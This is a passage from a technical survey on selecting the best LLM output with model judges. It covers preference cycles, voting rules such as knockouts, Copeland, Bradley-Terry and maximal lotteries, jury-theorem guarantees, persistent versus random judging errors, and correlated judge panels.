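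Cycles among the top candidates affect the choice most, but they aren't necessarily the most common. If the quality of eight candidates is normally distributed, the best two differ by 0.57 standard deviations on average and the middle two by only 0.31, so noise will cause more cycles in the middle. The top candidates can be closer together when quality has a ceiling, for example when several are fully correct.

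A cycle among candidates of nearly equal quality does little harm, since any of them is a reasonable choice. The harm is greater when the judge's preferences are close but the candidates differ substantially in quality. In the three-criteria example, A might be the only correct answer, yet counting criteria gives B and C an equal claim to win. None of these studies measured how much quality a selection system loses in such cases.

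### Filtering cyclic training data

A judge trained on another judge's verdicts can learn that judge's inconsistencies. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by filtering the training data. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 models, showing it each pair in both orders. Wherever cycles linked a group of answers, they ranked those answers by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that disagreed with the ranking, which removed about 20% of the data. They then trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest.

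Filtering reduced the trained judge's non-transitivity from 64.28% to 50.50%, averaged over five test sets. Discarding a random 20% of the data had little overall effect, so the improvement didn't come from having less data.

Both percentages are high because the measure counts answers instead of triples and treats any verdict that changes when the two answers are swapped as a tie. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that its verdict on the top and bottom answers changes when they are swapped. A chain of preferences runs from the top answer to the bottom one, and the tie leads back to the top. The measure then counts all seven answers as non-transitive, although no three of them form a cycle. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect less position bias.

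Filtering made the judge more consistent, but its agreement with human preferences rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. The small gain makes sense because the filter can't detect a consistent mistake. If Qwen2.5-Max had always preferred the longer answer, its verdicts would have contained no cycles and the filter would have kept them all.

### Transitive but wrong

If candidates have a single true order of quality, every cycle contains at least one wrong verdict, but verdicts can also be wrong without forming a cycle. A judge that always picks the longer answer has a perfect coefficient of consistency, as does any judge that gives each candidate one fixed score and compares the scores. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo produced so few true cycles in their study because, once averaging had cancelled its position bias, other biases, such as a preference for length, determined its choices.

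A judge can also be consistent within each run but change its ranking between runs. Pokharel and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B had the highest coefficient of consistency on all four of their datasets but never the most stable rankings across runs. Qwen2.5-7B had the most stable rankings on all four and the lowest coefficient on three.

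## Voting rules for turning comparisons into a winner

The selection rule can change the winner even when the judge's verdicts stay the same. Voting theorists have long studied this problem in elections, where a majority of voters, rather than a judge, decides each comparison.

### Tournament graphs and the top cycle

Suppose the judge has a fixed preference within each pair of candidates, with no ties. These preferences form a *tournament graph*, in which each candidate is a point and an arrow runs from the winner of each pair to the loser. The term covers any complete set of pairwise results, not only a knockout.

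The *top cycle* is the smallest group in which every member beats every candidate outside it. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (2019) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to check: a candidate belongs to the top cycle if a path of arrows leads from it to every other candidate. The top cycle contains only the Condorcet winner if there is one, and at least three candidates otherwise.

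Membership in the top cycle means little if the verdicts are close to random. If coin tosses decide all 28 comparisons among eight candidates, all eight are in the top cycle 88% of the time. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) proves that the top cycle of a large random tournament almost always contains every candidate, as long as the chance of an upset in each pair shrinks more slowly than 1/n as the number of candidates, n, grows.

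### Six rules and what they cost

- A *knockout* pairs the candidates and eliminates the loser of each match until one remains.
- *Copeland's rule* compares every pair and picks the candidate with the most wins, counting a tie as half a win. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* traces the idea to Ramon Llull in the 13th century.
- *Average win rate*, which voting theorists call the Borda rule, takes the probability that a candidate beats each of the others and picks the candidate with the highest average.
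- A *Bradley-Terry ranking* fits a strength to each candidate and picks the strongest.
- A *fixed baseline* rule compares every candidate with the same reference answer and picks the one most likely to beat it.
- A *maximal lottery* picks a candidate at random, with probabilities chosen so that no rival beats the lottery's pick more than half the time.

If the judge gives one win-or-lose verdict on every pair, Copeland's rule, average win rate and a Bradley-Terry ranking all order the candidates by their number of wins. They can differ when some preferences are stronger than others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains why Bradley-Terry still agrees with average win rate if the judge compares all pairs equally often. At the best fit, each candidate's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. The predicted rate rises with the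 candidate's Bradley-Terry strength, so the two rankings match.

A Bradley-Terry fit can also work when some pairs of candidates are never compared. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) describes a system for programming problems that compares each candidate with four random others, which takes 2n comparisons for n candidates. The table uses that figure.

| Rule | Comparisons | With 8 candidates | Always picks a Condorcet winner |
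|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | n − 1 | 7 | Yes |
| Fixed baseline | n | 8 | No |
| Bradley-Terry, four opponents each | 2n | 16 | No |
| Copeland | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | Yes |
| Average win rate | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | No |
| Maximal lottery | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | Yes |

A full round robin is often unnecessary. A system can find out whether eight candidates include a Condorcet winner by running a knockout and then comparing the winner with the four candidates it hasn't met. That takes 11 comparisons instead of 28. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) shows that the Copeland winner depends only on the results inside the top cycle, so finding it takes fewer comparisons if the top cycle is small.

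Choosing the pairs well also reduces the number of comparisons needed. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) simulated 100 items with known true values. Copeland's rule used all 4,950 pairs and beat a Bradley-Terry fit to about 550 random pairs. One version of a Swiss tournament, which matches items with similar records in each round, beat both with about 550 pairs. The simulated items had a single true order, so the test is weak evidence about judges whose preferences form systematic cycles.

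### Knockouts and their brackets

If the judge's preferences are fixed, the winner of any knockout is in the top cycle. Every other candidate was eliminated by one that either won the knockout or was eliminated later, so tracing the eliminations from any loser leads to the winner. In reverse, those steps form a path of arrows from the winner to that loser, so the winner has a path to every other candidate.

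A Condorcet winner wins under any bracket because it is the only member of the top cycle. If the judge's Condorcet winner is a wrong answer, every bracket will select that answer.

When the top cycle has several members, the bracket can decide which of them wins. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three beat a weaker candidate, D. There are three possible brackets:

| First round | Final | Winner |
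|---|---|---|
| A against D, B against C | A beats B | A |
| B against D, A against C | B beats C | B |
| C against D, A against B | C beats A | C |

Whichever candidate draws D wins the tournament, because the other match eliminates the only opponent that could beat it. A random draw gives A, B and C a one-third chance each. If a program always paired candidates in the order they were generated, the winner would depend on that order. The draw may matter less in practice than this example suggests, and Guan and Du report that it was rarely a concern in their tests.

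A fixed baseline creates the same problem. If A is the baseline, only C beats it, so C wins. If B is the baseline, A wins, and if C is the baseline, B wins.

### Near-copies of the same answer

Copeland's rule doesn't need a bracket. In the example above, A, B and C have two wins each and tie for first place. Now add B′, an exact copy of B. The judge treats B′ just as it treats B, and declares a tie between the two. A now has three wins, over B, B′ and D. B and B′ have two and a half each, and C still has two. A becomes the sole winner, although the judge hasn't changed its preference between any two of the original candidates. (If the judge must choose between the copies, one of them also gets three wins and ties with A.)

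Copying a candidate helps whichever candidate beats it. Copying also affects knockouts. If B′ takes D's place in the bracket, A wins in two of the three possible draws, B or B′ wins in the third, and C can't win.

This matters because generators often produce near-copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's outputs tend to cluster around a few kinds of answer, each with many possible wordings. The number of versions of an answer in the pool then reflects the generator's tendencies as much as anyone's preferences. A program can easily merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

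Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that near-copies can also distort a standard Bradley-Terry fit. They correct this by weighting each candidate by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so candidates in a crowded region get small weights. In the example, giving B and B′ half weight each and leaving out the tie between them restores the three-way tie at two wins each.

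Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on model-written answers to one prompt, with language models as annotators. Adding near-copies changed the standard fit much more than the weighted one. But the method depends on how the program measures distance between answers. It may measure almost no distance between two proofs that differ in one crucial sign, even though only one is correct.

Discounting copies can also discard useful evidence. When a generator attempts a maths problem many times, the answer it reaches most often is more likely to be right, which is why majority voting works. The number of copies is less informative for a poem or an essay, where repetition may only reflect the generator's most common style.

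### When the rules disagree

Suppose the judge prefers A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 95% | 70% |
| C | 45% | 5% | – | 25% |

A is the Condorcet winner, so Copeland's rule picks A, as does any knockout that decides each match by the judge's majority verdict. A Bradley-Terry ranking picks B because B has the highest average win rate. The fitted model predicts that B will beat A 61% of the time, although the judge prefers B in only 45% of comparisons between the two.

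The number of verdicts per match can also change the result. In a randomly drawn knockout with one verdict per match, where one candidate goes straight to the final, B wins 51% of the time and A wins 38.5%.

The case for A is that the judge prefers it to each alternative. B has the highest average win rate only because it beats C so often, and no rule would select C. Without C, every rule here would choose A. Under average win rate, a developer could therefore change the winner from A to B just by adding a weak candidate to the pool.

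The case for B is that the strength of a preference carries information. A's 55% win rate over B is a lead of only 0.2 in log-odds, which a small persistent error, such as a bonus for length, could easily produce. The results against C favor B. B leads C by 2.9 and A leads C by 0.2, so B should lead A by 2.7 if each candidate has a single strength.

The better choice depends on why the percentages don't fit a single scale. A is the right answer if comparing it directly with B exposes a real flaw in B that a comparison with C would miss, but B is probably the right answer if an error distorted the direct comparison. A developer can't tell from the percentages alone which case applies, and would need to collect reference labels for prompts where the rules disagree and check which rule picks the better answer more often.

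Some rules combine the two approaches. Baldwin's rule removes the candidate with the lowest average win rate, recalculates the averages and repeats. Here it removes C, and A then beats B by 55% to 45%. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) proves that this rule and a family of similar ones always select a Condorcet winner if there is one. These rules need no more comparisons than average win rate does, but B loses the advantage of its large win over C.

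### What Arrow's theorem covers

In 1950 Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that combine several voters' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He proved that no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- If every voter prefers A to B, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how voters order those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).
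- No single voter always decides the result.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the third condition with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats red by three votes to two. But if a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. If green were not an option, blue would win, even though nobody's preference between red and blue had changed.

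Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a single judge with fixed preferences. If those preferences form a ranking, the system can use it directly. If they contain a cycle, the theorem doesn't cover them, because it takes only rankings as input. The theorem does apply when a developer treats criteria or samples as voters, such as when a judge ranks the candidates separately for correctness, clarity and brevity, or produces a new ranking each time it runs.

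Even then, the theorem covers only rules that use nothing but rankings. If a judge scores each criterion on a common scale, the system can add the scores, and a third candidate won't affect the order of the other two. The theorem also proves only that each rule breaks a condition for some set of rankings, and those rankings may seldom occur in practice.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery avoids choosing arbitrarily within a cycle by choosing at random. Let M(x, y) be the probability that the judge prefers x to y minus the probability that it prefers y to x. The lottery gives each candidate x a probability p(x) such that, for every candidate y:

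Σₓ p(x) × M(x, y) ≥ 0

The judge will prefer the lottery's pick to any given rival at least half the time. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the lottery's probabilities quickly.

In the earlier example with D, the lottery picks A, B and C with probability one third each and never picks D. The probabilities become unequal when the preferences differ in strength. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 90% of the time. The lottery then picks A 29% of the time, B 57% and C 14%. It picks C least often even though C has the highest average win rate, at 60%. That average depends on C's large win over A, and a lottery that often picked C would lose too often to B.

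Maura-Rivero and colleagues give several arguments for the method. It always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one. If an output is duplicated, the copies split its probability and the other outputs' probabilities stay the same. They also cite a proof that the method is the only rule that satisfies a version of Arrow's main conditions when the result is allowed to be random.

They then trained copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B on 2,048 simulated preferences between colours. With the preferences described above, standard training on a reward model produced a model that chose red almost every time, but blue when green was not an option. A method that approximates a maximal lottery led to blue in both cases. When the preferences formed a cycle, the lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time, while standard training settled on one arbitrary colour. These results confirm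 the theory in a very simple setting, but the experiment didn't test whether a lottery picks better answers.

The protection against copies is also fragile. If A beats B 50.1% of the time, the lottery always picks A. If we then add a near-copy of B that beats both A and B 50.1% of the time, the lottery always picks the copy. Halpern and colleagues note that such changes can occur no matter how similar the copy is to the original.

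The lottery's main drawback is that its result can be random. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that the result is random exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that in this case, if there are no ties, at least three candidates have a chance of winning. The same system can therefore give different answers to two users who supply the same prompt and candidates, which makes it harder to test and explain. A knockout with a random draw has the same problem. In the example with D, it gives the same probabilities as the lottery, but a developer using the knockout may not notice that chance decided the winner.

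Picking the winner by lottery makes most sense when a cycle reflects a real disagreement, such as one between people with different tastes. Liu and colleagues regard the randomness as a benefit in that case because it preserves minority preferences. The argument is weaker for a maths problem with one correct answer. If the judge's errors put that answer in an even three-way cycle, the lottery returns it only a third of the time.

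A developer who wants a fixed answer can use the strengths of the preferences to break the cycle. *The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) describes several rules that do this, all of which resist distortion from exact copies of an output. The basic idea is to discard the weakest win in each cycle. In the cycle with win rates of 60%, 70% and 90%, the weakest is A's 60% win over B, and discarding it leaves B unbeaten.

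The River rule goes through the pairwise wins from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would complete a cycle or give a candidate a second defeat. The winner is the only candidate left without a defeat. Unlike with the other rules it was compared with, River's winner stays the same when someone adds a candidate that every voter ranks below an existing one. All of these rules need a comparison of every pair, and a tie-breaker when the wins in a cycle are equally strong.

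### Tests on model outputs

Yao and colleagues compared several rules on solutions that many different models had written to problems from four 2025 maths competitions. GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. The table averages accuracy over the four competitions, using a random 10% or 50% of the available solutions to each problem:

| Rule | 10% of solutions | 50% of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| One random solution | 75.5% | 75.4% |
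| Majority vote, no judge | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| Knockout | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| Copeland | 88.0% | 81.3% |
| Bradley-Terry | 88.5% | 83.0% |
| Elo | 84.3% | 75.2% |
| Average win rate plus individual scores | 96.7% | 97.0% |

Copeland's rule and Bradley-Terry did worse with more solutions, while the knockout did better. This doesn't establish that knockouts are the better rule, because Copeland, Bradley-Terry and Elo compared only the four most common answers and ignored how many solutions supported each one. Majority voting relies on those counts, and its results show that they were valuable.

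Results with weaker generators support this explanation. On AIME 2025 problems, Yao and colleagues used only solutions from the three weakest models, which were usually wrong. The knockout was right 9.3% of the time and majority voting 19.6%, compared with 26.7% for Copeland and 27.0% for Bradley-Terry. With the thirty weakest models, which included much better ones, the knockout was right 83.6% of the time and majority voting 83.3%, compared with 63.7% for Copeland and 60.7% for Bradley-Terry. Rules that ignore the number of copies seem to do better when the most common answer is often wrong.

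The Elo result is a poor guide to Elo in general, because Yao and colleagues moved ratings by up to 400 points after each comparison. Chess federations typically use a maximum of 10 to 40. With updates that large, a few late results could decide the winner. The last row of the table doesn't test average win rate alone, because that rule also added up the judge's separate scores for all the solutions that supported an answer.

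Comparing more answers can lower accuracy. Yao and colleagues tested their own rule on eight difficult problems, using only pairwise comparisons. Accuracy fell from 85.6% when the judge compared the ten most common answers to 63.1% when it compared the twenty most common, while the cost of judging rose from about $13 to $39. The rarer answers were probably mostly wrong, and each one gave the judge another chance to make a mistake.

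*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether to compare candidates or score them directly. OpenAI's model o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems, and human experts graded all 464 proofs from 0 to 7. The same model selected one proof per problem in different ways. Direct scoring used the median of five separate scores for each proof. The all-pairs tournament, which is Copeland's rule, needed 120 comparisons per problem, and the knockout needed 15.

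Direct scoring beat both tournament forms at every pool size. With all 16 candidates, the proofs selected by direct scoring had an average human grade of 4.14. Always choosing the best proof would have given an average of 4.62, and using a judge that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect gave 2.48. Both tournament forms still did clearly better than a random choice.

The winning scorer, however, received a reference solution and a detailed marking scheme for each problem, and it did much worse without them. Ma and colleagues conclude that a strong scorer with good background material matters more than repeated comparisons. Their result is a good reason to try direct scoring when a marking scheme is available, as it is for competition problems. It is weaker evidence for direct scoring of research questions or open-ended writing, where nobody has a reference solution.

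## Repeating comparisons: random noise and persistent error

Asking a judge to compare the same two outputs several times and taking the majority verdict reduces errors caused by random noise. But when the judge usually gets a particular pair wrong, repetition makes the majority verdict more likely to be wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The basic result comes from Condorcet, who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists its ingredients: a choice between two options, a majority vote, and simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. If each of k voters is right with probability p, independently of the others, and k is odd, then:

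P(majority is right) = Σ C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)^(k−j), summed over every j above k/2

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters from k. As k grows, this probability approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it. This happens because the share of correct votes settles near p, and the majority depends only on which side of one half that share falls. The probability converges quickly when p is far from one half. For p above one half, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a wrong majority by exp(−2k(p − ½)²).

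In a selection system, the voters are repeated queries to one judge about one pair of candidates. The queries are independent if each uses its own randomness, for example through sampling. But p, the probability that a query picks the better candidate, is specific to the pair, and a judge that is right about most pairs can still have a p below one half for some of them.

### A judge that is usually right

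Suppose a judge compares a correct answer with a wrong one. On 80% of prompts it picks the correct answer with probability 0.7, and on the other 20% with probability 0.4. Taking the majority of several verdicts gives these results:

| Verdicts | Accuracy on the 80% | Accuracy on the 20% | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 73% |
| 31 | 99% | 13% | 82% |
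| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Five verdicts raise overall accuracy by nine points because repetition reduces random noise. Repetition also amplifies persistent error, so on the fifth of prompts where the judge is usually wrong, accuracy falls from 40% to 32% and would approach zero with more verdicts. A developer who looks only at the average will conclude that repetition works and miss the decline on these prompts.

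Overall accuracy peaks at 31 verdicts and then falls back to 80%. By that point, accuracy on the good prompts can barely rise any further, while accuracy on the bad ones is still falling.

A developer who measured an average accuracy of 64% and applied the theorem to it would expect the majority of 31 verdicts to be right 95% of the time. The theorem doesn't apply to the average, because verdicts on the same prompt share that prompt's difficulty. The resulting correlation between two verdicts is only 0.06, but it limits accuracy to 82%.

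Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) argue that voter independence generally fails, and prove under weaker premises that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. Large numbers of verdicts are also fallible in the example, but 31 verdicts do better than any larger number, so whether larger groups are better depends on the mix of problems.

Repeating each comparison only once is a poor test for persistent error. The judge in the example is right both times on 42.4% of prompts, compared with 41.0% for a judge that is right 64% of the time on every prompt. Detecting that difference would take thousands of labelled pairs. With 31 verdicts per pair, the majority verdict is right 82% of the time for the judge in the example and 95% for the other, and about a hundred labelled pairs would usually be enough to tell them apart.

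### A guarantee for knockouts

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, extend this reasoning from one comparison to a whole tournament. A generator writes n solutions, each either correct or incorrect. A randomly drawn knockout selects one, and the majority of k verdicts decides each match, with ties broken at random. The guarantee needs these assumptions:

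- The generator produces a correct solution with some probability g above zero, independently each time.
- For every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, the judge picks the correct one with probability at least c, where c is above one half.
- The verdicts are independent of one another.

Then the chance that the knockout returns an incorrect solution has an upper limit:

P(failure) ≤ (1 − g)ⁿ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ × exp(−2k(c − ½)²)

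The first term is the chance that the pool contains no correct solution. The second bounds the chance that an incorrect solution wins when the pool contains a correct one. When a correct solution meets an incorrect one, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the correct one loses. When two correct solutions meet, the winner is correct either way. A correct solution's path through the bracket has ⌈log₂ n⌉ matches (log₂ n rounded up), so the total chance of an error is at most that many times the chance of an error in one match. Both terms shrink exponentially, the first as n grows and the second as k grows.

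Chen and colleagues also prove that adding candidates is enough by itself, even with one verdict per match. Let s be the chance that a solution entering a round is correct. The winner of a match is correct if both solutions are, or if exactly one is and the judge picks it. If the judge picks it with probability exactly c, then:

chance in the next round = s² + 2s(1 − s)c

This is larger than s whenever c is above one half. For example, if 10% of solutions are correct and c is 0.7, a knockout of 64 returns a correct solution 50% of the time with one verdict per match and 84% with five. Reaching 85% with single verdicts takes 1,024 candidates. Repetition takes far fewer model calls here, 379 compared with 2,047.

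If c is below one half, the same formula implies that taking more verdicts per match makes a correct solution less likely to win. When half the solutions are correct and c is 0.4, a knockout of 64 returns a correct one 23% of the time with one verdict per match and 8% with five. Choosing at random would give 50%.

Persistent error breaks the second assumption, which is that the judge does better than a coin toss on every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, not just on average. A judge that always gives the same answer to the same pair meets this assumption only if it never prefers an incorrect solution to a correct one.

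### A guarantee for leagues

Chen and colleagues also analyse a league, which compares each candidate with k random opponents and picks the one with the highest average win rate. This needs a different assumption about the judge. With some probability h above zero, the generator must produce a correct solution whose average win rate, against the generator's usual output, exceeds that of every incorrect solution by at least Δ. The bound is:

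P(failure) ≤ (1 − h)ⁿ + 2n × exp(−kΔ²/8) + 2n × exp(−(n − 1)Δ²/8)

The first term again covers pools without a suitable solution. The other two cover errors in the estimated win rates, which arise because each candidate is compared with only k others and because the pool is only a sample of what the generator could write. If every estimate is within Δ/2 of its true value, no incorrect solution can have a higher estimated win rate than the strong correct one.

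A league can pick the correct solution despite some persistent judging errors that make a knockout fail. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the generator writes a correct solution A 20% of the time, an incorrect solution B 20% of the time and another incorrect solution C 60% of the time. The judge prefers A to B only 40% of the time, but it prefers A to C 90% of the time and B to C half the time. The average win rates are 72% for A, 52% for B and 42% for C, so a large enough league picks A. In a knockout with very many verdicts per match, B always beats A. With 8 candidates, A still wins 36% of the time, because many of its opponents are C, which it beats. With 64 candidates, A is more likely to meet B, and it wins only 6% of the time.

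The league ranks solutions by average win rate, so large wins over weak candidates can put an incorrect solution ahead of a correct one that beats it directly. A persistent bias in the judge, such as a preference for longer solutions, could also raise an incorrect solution's win rate, and more comparisons would only measure that inflated rate more precisely.

### Tests of the guarantees

Chen and colleagues tested both methods mainly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Their main models were Llama3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, and a mixture in which each wrote half the solutions and made half the comparisons. Both models are far behind current ones. With four verdicts per match, the mixture's accuracy rose from 45% for a single solution to 55% for a knockout of 64 candidates. A league of 16 reached 53%, and four or five opponents per candidate worked about as well as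 all fifteen.

For the mixture, a knockout among 8 solutions also beat a majority vote over 64 while using fewer model calls, but the knockout did not consistently beat majority voting for Llama alone.

The guarantees cover only questions that meet the assumptions. To check this, Chen and colleagues estimated the judge's accuracy on each question and kept those where it was above one half and the pool contained both correct and incorrect answers. In new runs on these questions, knockout accuracy rose from 55% to 80% and then levelled off. Keeping only questions with higher estimated accuracy brought the final result closer to 100%. Accuracy can level off below 100% because the estimate is a weighted average over many pairs, and an average above one half can include pairs on which the judge is usually wrong.

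The experiments support the assumptions more than the bounds. For a league of 16, the bound exceeds 1 for every possible Δ, so it guarantees nothing. For a knockout of 64 with four verdicts per match, the first knockout bound can't guarantee a failure rate below 81%, even for a perfect judge.

Adding verdicts also hardly changed accuracy beyond two per match for a single model, or four for the mixture. Two verdicts covered both orders of the candidates, and four covered both orders with both models. Chen and colleagues attribute the plateau to the judge's low temperature of 0.1, which made its answers nearly repeatable. Further queries therefore mostly returned the same answers and weren't the independent votes that the theorem requires.

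### Errors that change and errors that stay fixed

Computer scientists studied both kinds of error long before language models. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) assume that every comparison, including a repeat, has an independent chance of being wrong. Finding the best of n items with a failure probability of at most Q then takes a number of comparisons proportional to n × log(1/Q). Sorting all the items takes more, in proportion to n × log(n/Q).

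One of their methods is a knockout that plays one game per match in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on. Most matches happen early, so the longer matches at the end add few games, and the total never exceeds 3n games for n candidates. Suppose the best of 64 candidates wins each game with probability 0.7. This schedule takes 177 games and selects the best candidate 33% of the time, while playing three games in every match takes 189 games and succeeds 23% of the time. To lower the failure probability, the system multiplies the number of games per match by the same factor in every round.

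*On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows how the number of comparisons needed depends on the judge's accuracy. When the judge is only slightly better than chance, halving its advantage over chance roughly quadruples that number, so a judge that is right 55% of the time needs about four times as many comparisons as one that is right 60% of the time. The number of comparisons grows with n, the number of outputs, if the system chooses each comparison in light of earlier results, but with n² if it fixes the schedule in advance.

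Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, study the opposite case, in which each pair has one answer that never changes, though errors are still independent between pairs. No method can then recover the true order of a large set, because only one unreliable answer separates each candidate from its neighbour. But the order that contradicts the fewest answers is usually close to the true one. The total number of places by which candidates are displaced grows in proportion to the number of candidates, n, so the average candidate is off by a roughly constant number of places. The largest displacement grows only as log n. For a candidate to end up m places too high or low, about half of its comparisons with the candidates in between must be wrong, and the chance of this falls exponentially with m.

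*An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can guarantee slower growth in either measure. When every answer has the same probability of being wrong, and that probability is below one quarter, the paper's algorithm achieves both limits in time proportional to n log n, as fast as sorting without errors.

The difference between random and persistent error matters most at the top of the ranking. Suppose the judge always gives the same answer for a given pair, and that answer has a 0.3 probability of being wrong. The best two candidates are equally likely to beat any of the others, so those results don't show which of the two is better. Only their direct comparison does, so no selection rule can find the best candidate more than 70% of the time. If errors were independent each time a comparison was repeated,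 enough repeats could bring that rate as close to 100% as desired.

More candidates can still help when the judge would repeat the same error every time it compared a given pair. A knockout never compares the same pair twice, so if errors are independent across pairs and each match gets one verdict, the result doesn't depend on whether errors would recur. In the earlier example where 10% of solutions were correct, a knockout of 64 would still return a correct one 50% of the time. Taking five verdicts per match would leave that figure at 50%, whereas with random errors it would raise it to 84%.

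Real judges often violate even the weaker assumption that errors are independent between pairs. If a judge gives long answers a bonus, a long answer can beat every better one, and all of those errors have the same cause. Braverman and Mossel note that their proofs don't need full independence if each comparison is still likely to be correct whatever the results of the others. A length bonus violates this condition too, because a long answer that has beaten several better ones will probably beat the next, and nothing limits how far it can rise above its true position.

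### Repeating a question or changing it

If repeated queries return the same mistake, asking a different question may be more useful. Guan and Du tested this with their knockout of eight solutions. In one version, a single generic query asked which solution was better. In another, the judge answered the generic query five times and the majority decided. The full method used five queries with different criteria. All three versions judged each pair in both orders, and the last two used the same number of queries. With solutions from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini as the judge, accuracy was:

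| Task | One generic query | Five repeats | Five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 66.7% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| HMMT (competition maths) | 28.0% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 10.3% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Chess Validity (finding a legal move) | 59.3% | 61.7% | 70.0% |

On the 150 AIME problems, repeating the query solved four more problems than asking once, and using different criteria solved twenty more than repeating. Five criteria also beat five repeats on a fifth task, choosing strong chess moves. When Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote the solutions, five criteria beat five repeats on all five tasks.

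This is the pattern to expect if most of the generic judge's mistakes are persistent. It isn't proof, because the prompts may have differed in more than their criteria. The prompts for the separate criteria told the judge to think out loud, and if the generic prompt didn't, that alone could have helped. A more direct test would be to label individual matches and measure how often the generic judge repeated its mistakes.

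Guan and Du also checked whether a knockout was reasonable given these verdicts. For individual criteria, the judges' preferences were transitive in 89% to 98% of triples. At 89%, about six of the 56 triples in a pool of eight would be intransitive. These figures don't cover any cycles in the combined vote that decides each match.

The draw, or seeding, had little effect on average scores. Over five random draws, accuracy on AIME with GPT-5.2 ranged from 80.7% to 84.0%. Guan and Du explain that most problems had several correct candidates, so one unlucky match didn't eliminate them all. But results on individual problems can change even when the average is stable, and the draw's effect wasn't always small compared with the method's advantage. On HMMT, accuracy ranged from 36.6% to 40.9%, and the worst draw only equalled the baseline in which judges approved or rejected each solution separately.

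Comparing each candidate with more opponents helped on Chess Validity. With GPT-5.2's solutions, a full round robin was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the knockout. The highest possible score was 80%, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. A round robin doesn't repeat any comparison, but a correct candidate that loses one match can still make up for it in others.

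Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. Guan and Du didn't test summaries, long-form writing or code, and their judges mostly came from the same model family as the generators. Other results suggest that the value of extra comparisons depends on the task. In *Knockout LLM Assessment*, Llama 3.1 70B scored university exam answers and translations, either one at a time or by averaging its scores from a knockout tournament in which it judged each pair in both orders. The tournament raised the correlation with expert grades from 0.62 to 0.65 for individual exam answers, but lowered the correlation for translations from 0.40 to 0.27.

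## Panels of judges that make the same mistakes

A judge repeats its persistent errors when asked again, so many systems ask several models instead and average their scores or take a majority vote. But a *shared error*, one that several judges make on the same item, remains no matter how many of those judges are asked.

### The effective number of judges

Suppose k judges score the same candidates. Each judge's error has mean zero and variance σ², and the correlation between two judges' errors averages r over all pairs. The variance of the summed errors consists of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, which average rσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the panel's average error:

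Var(average error) = (kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²) / k² = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If the errors were independent, this would be σ²/k. A correlated panel is therefore only as reliable as a smaller panel of independent judges, whose size is the *effective number of judges*:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When averaging scores, a panel of k judges with average correlation r is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, this is 9/4.128, or 2.18. Adding judges can't raise it above 1/r, which is about 2.6, if the average correlation stays the same. If each judge's score has variance σ², the variance of the panel's average is rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/k, and a larger panel shrinks only the second term.

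| Judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |

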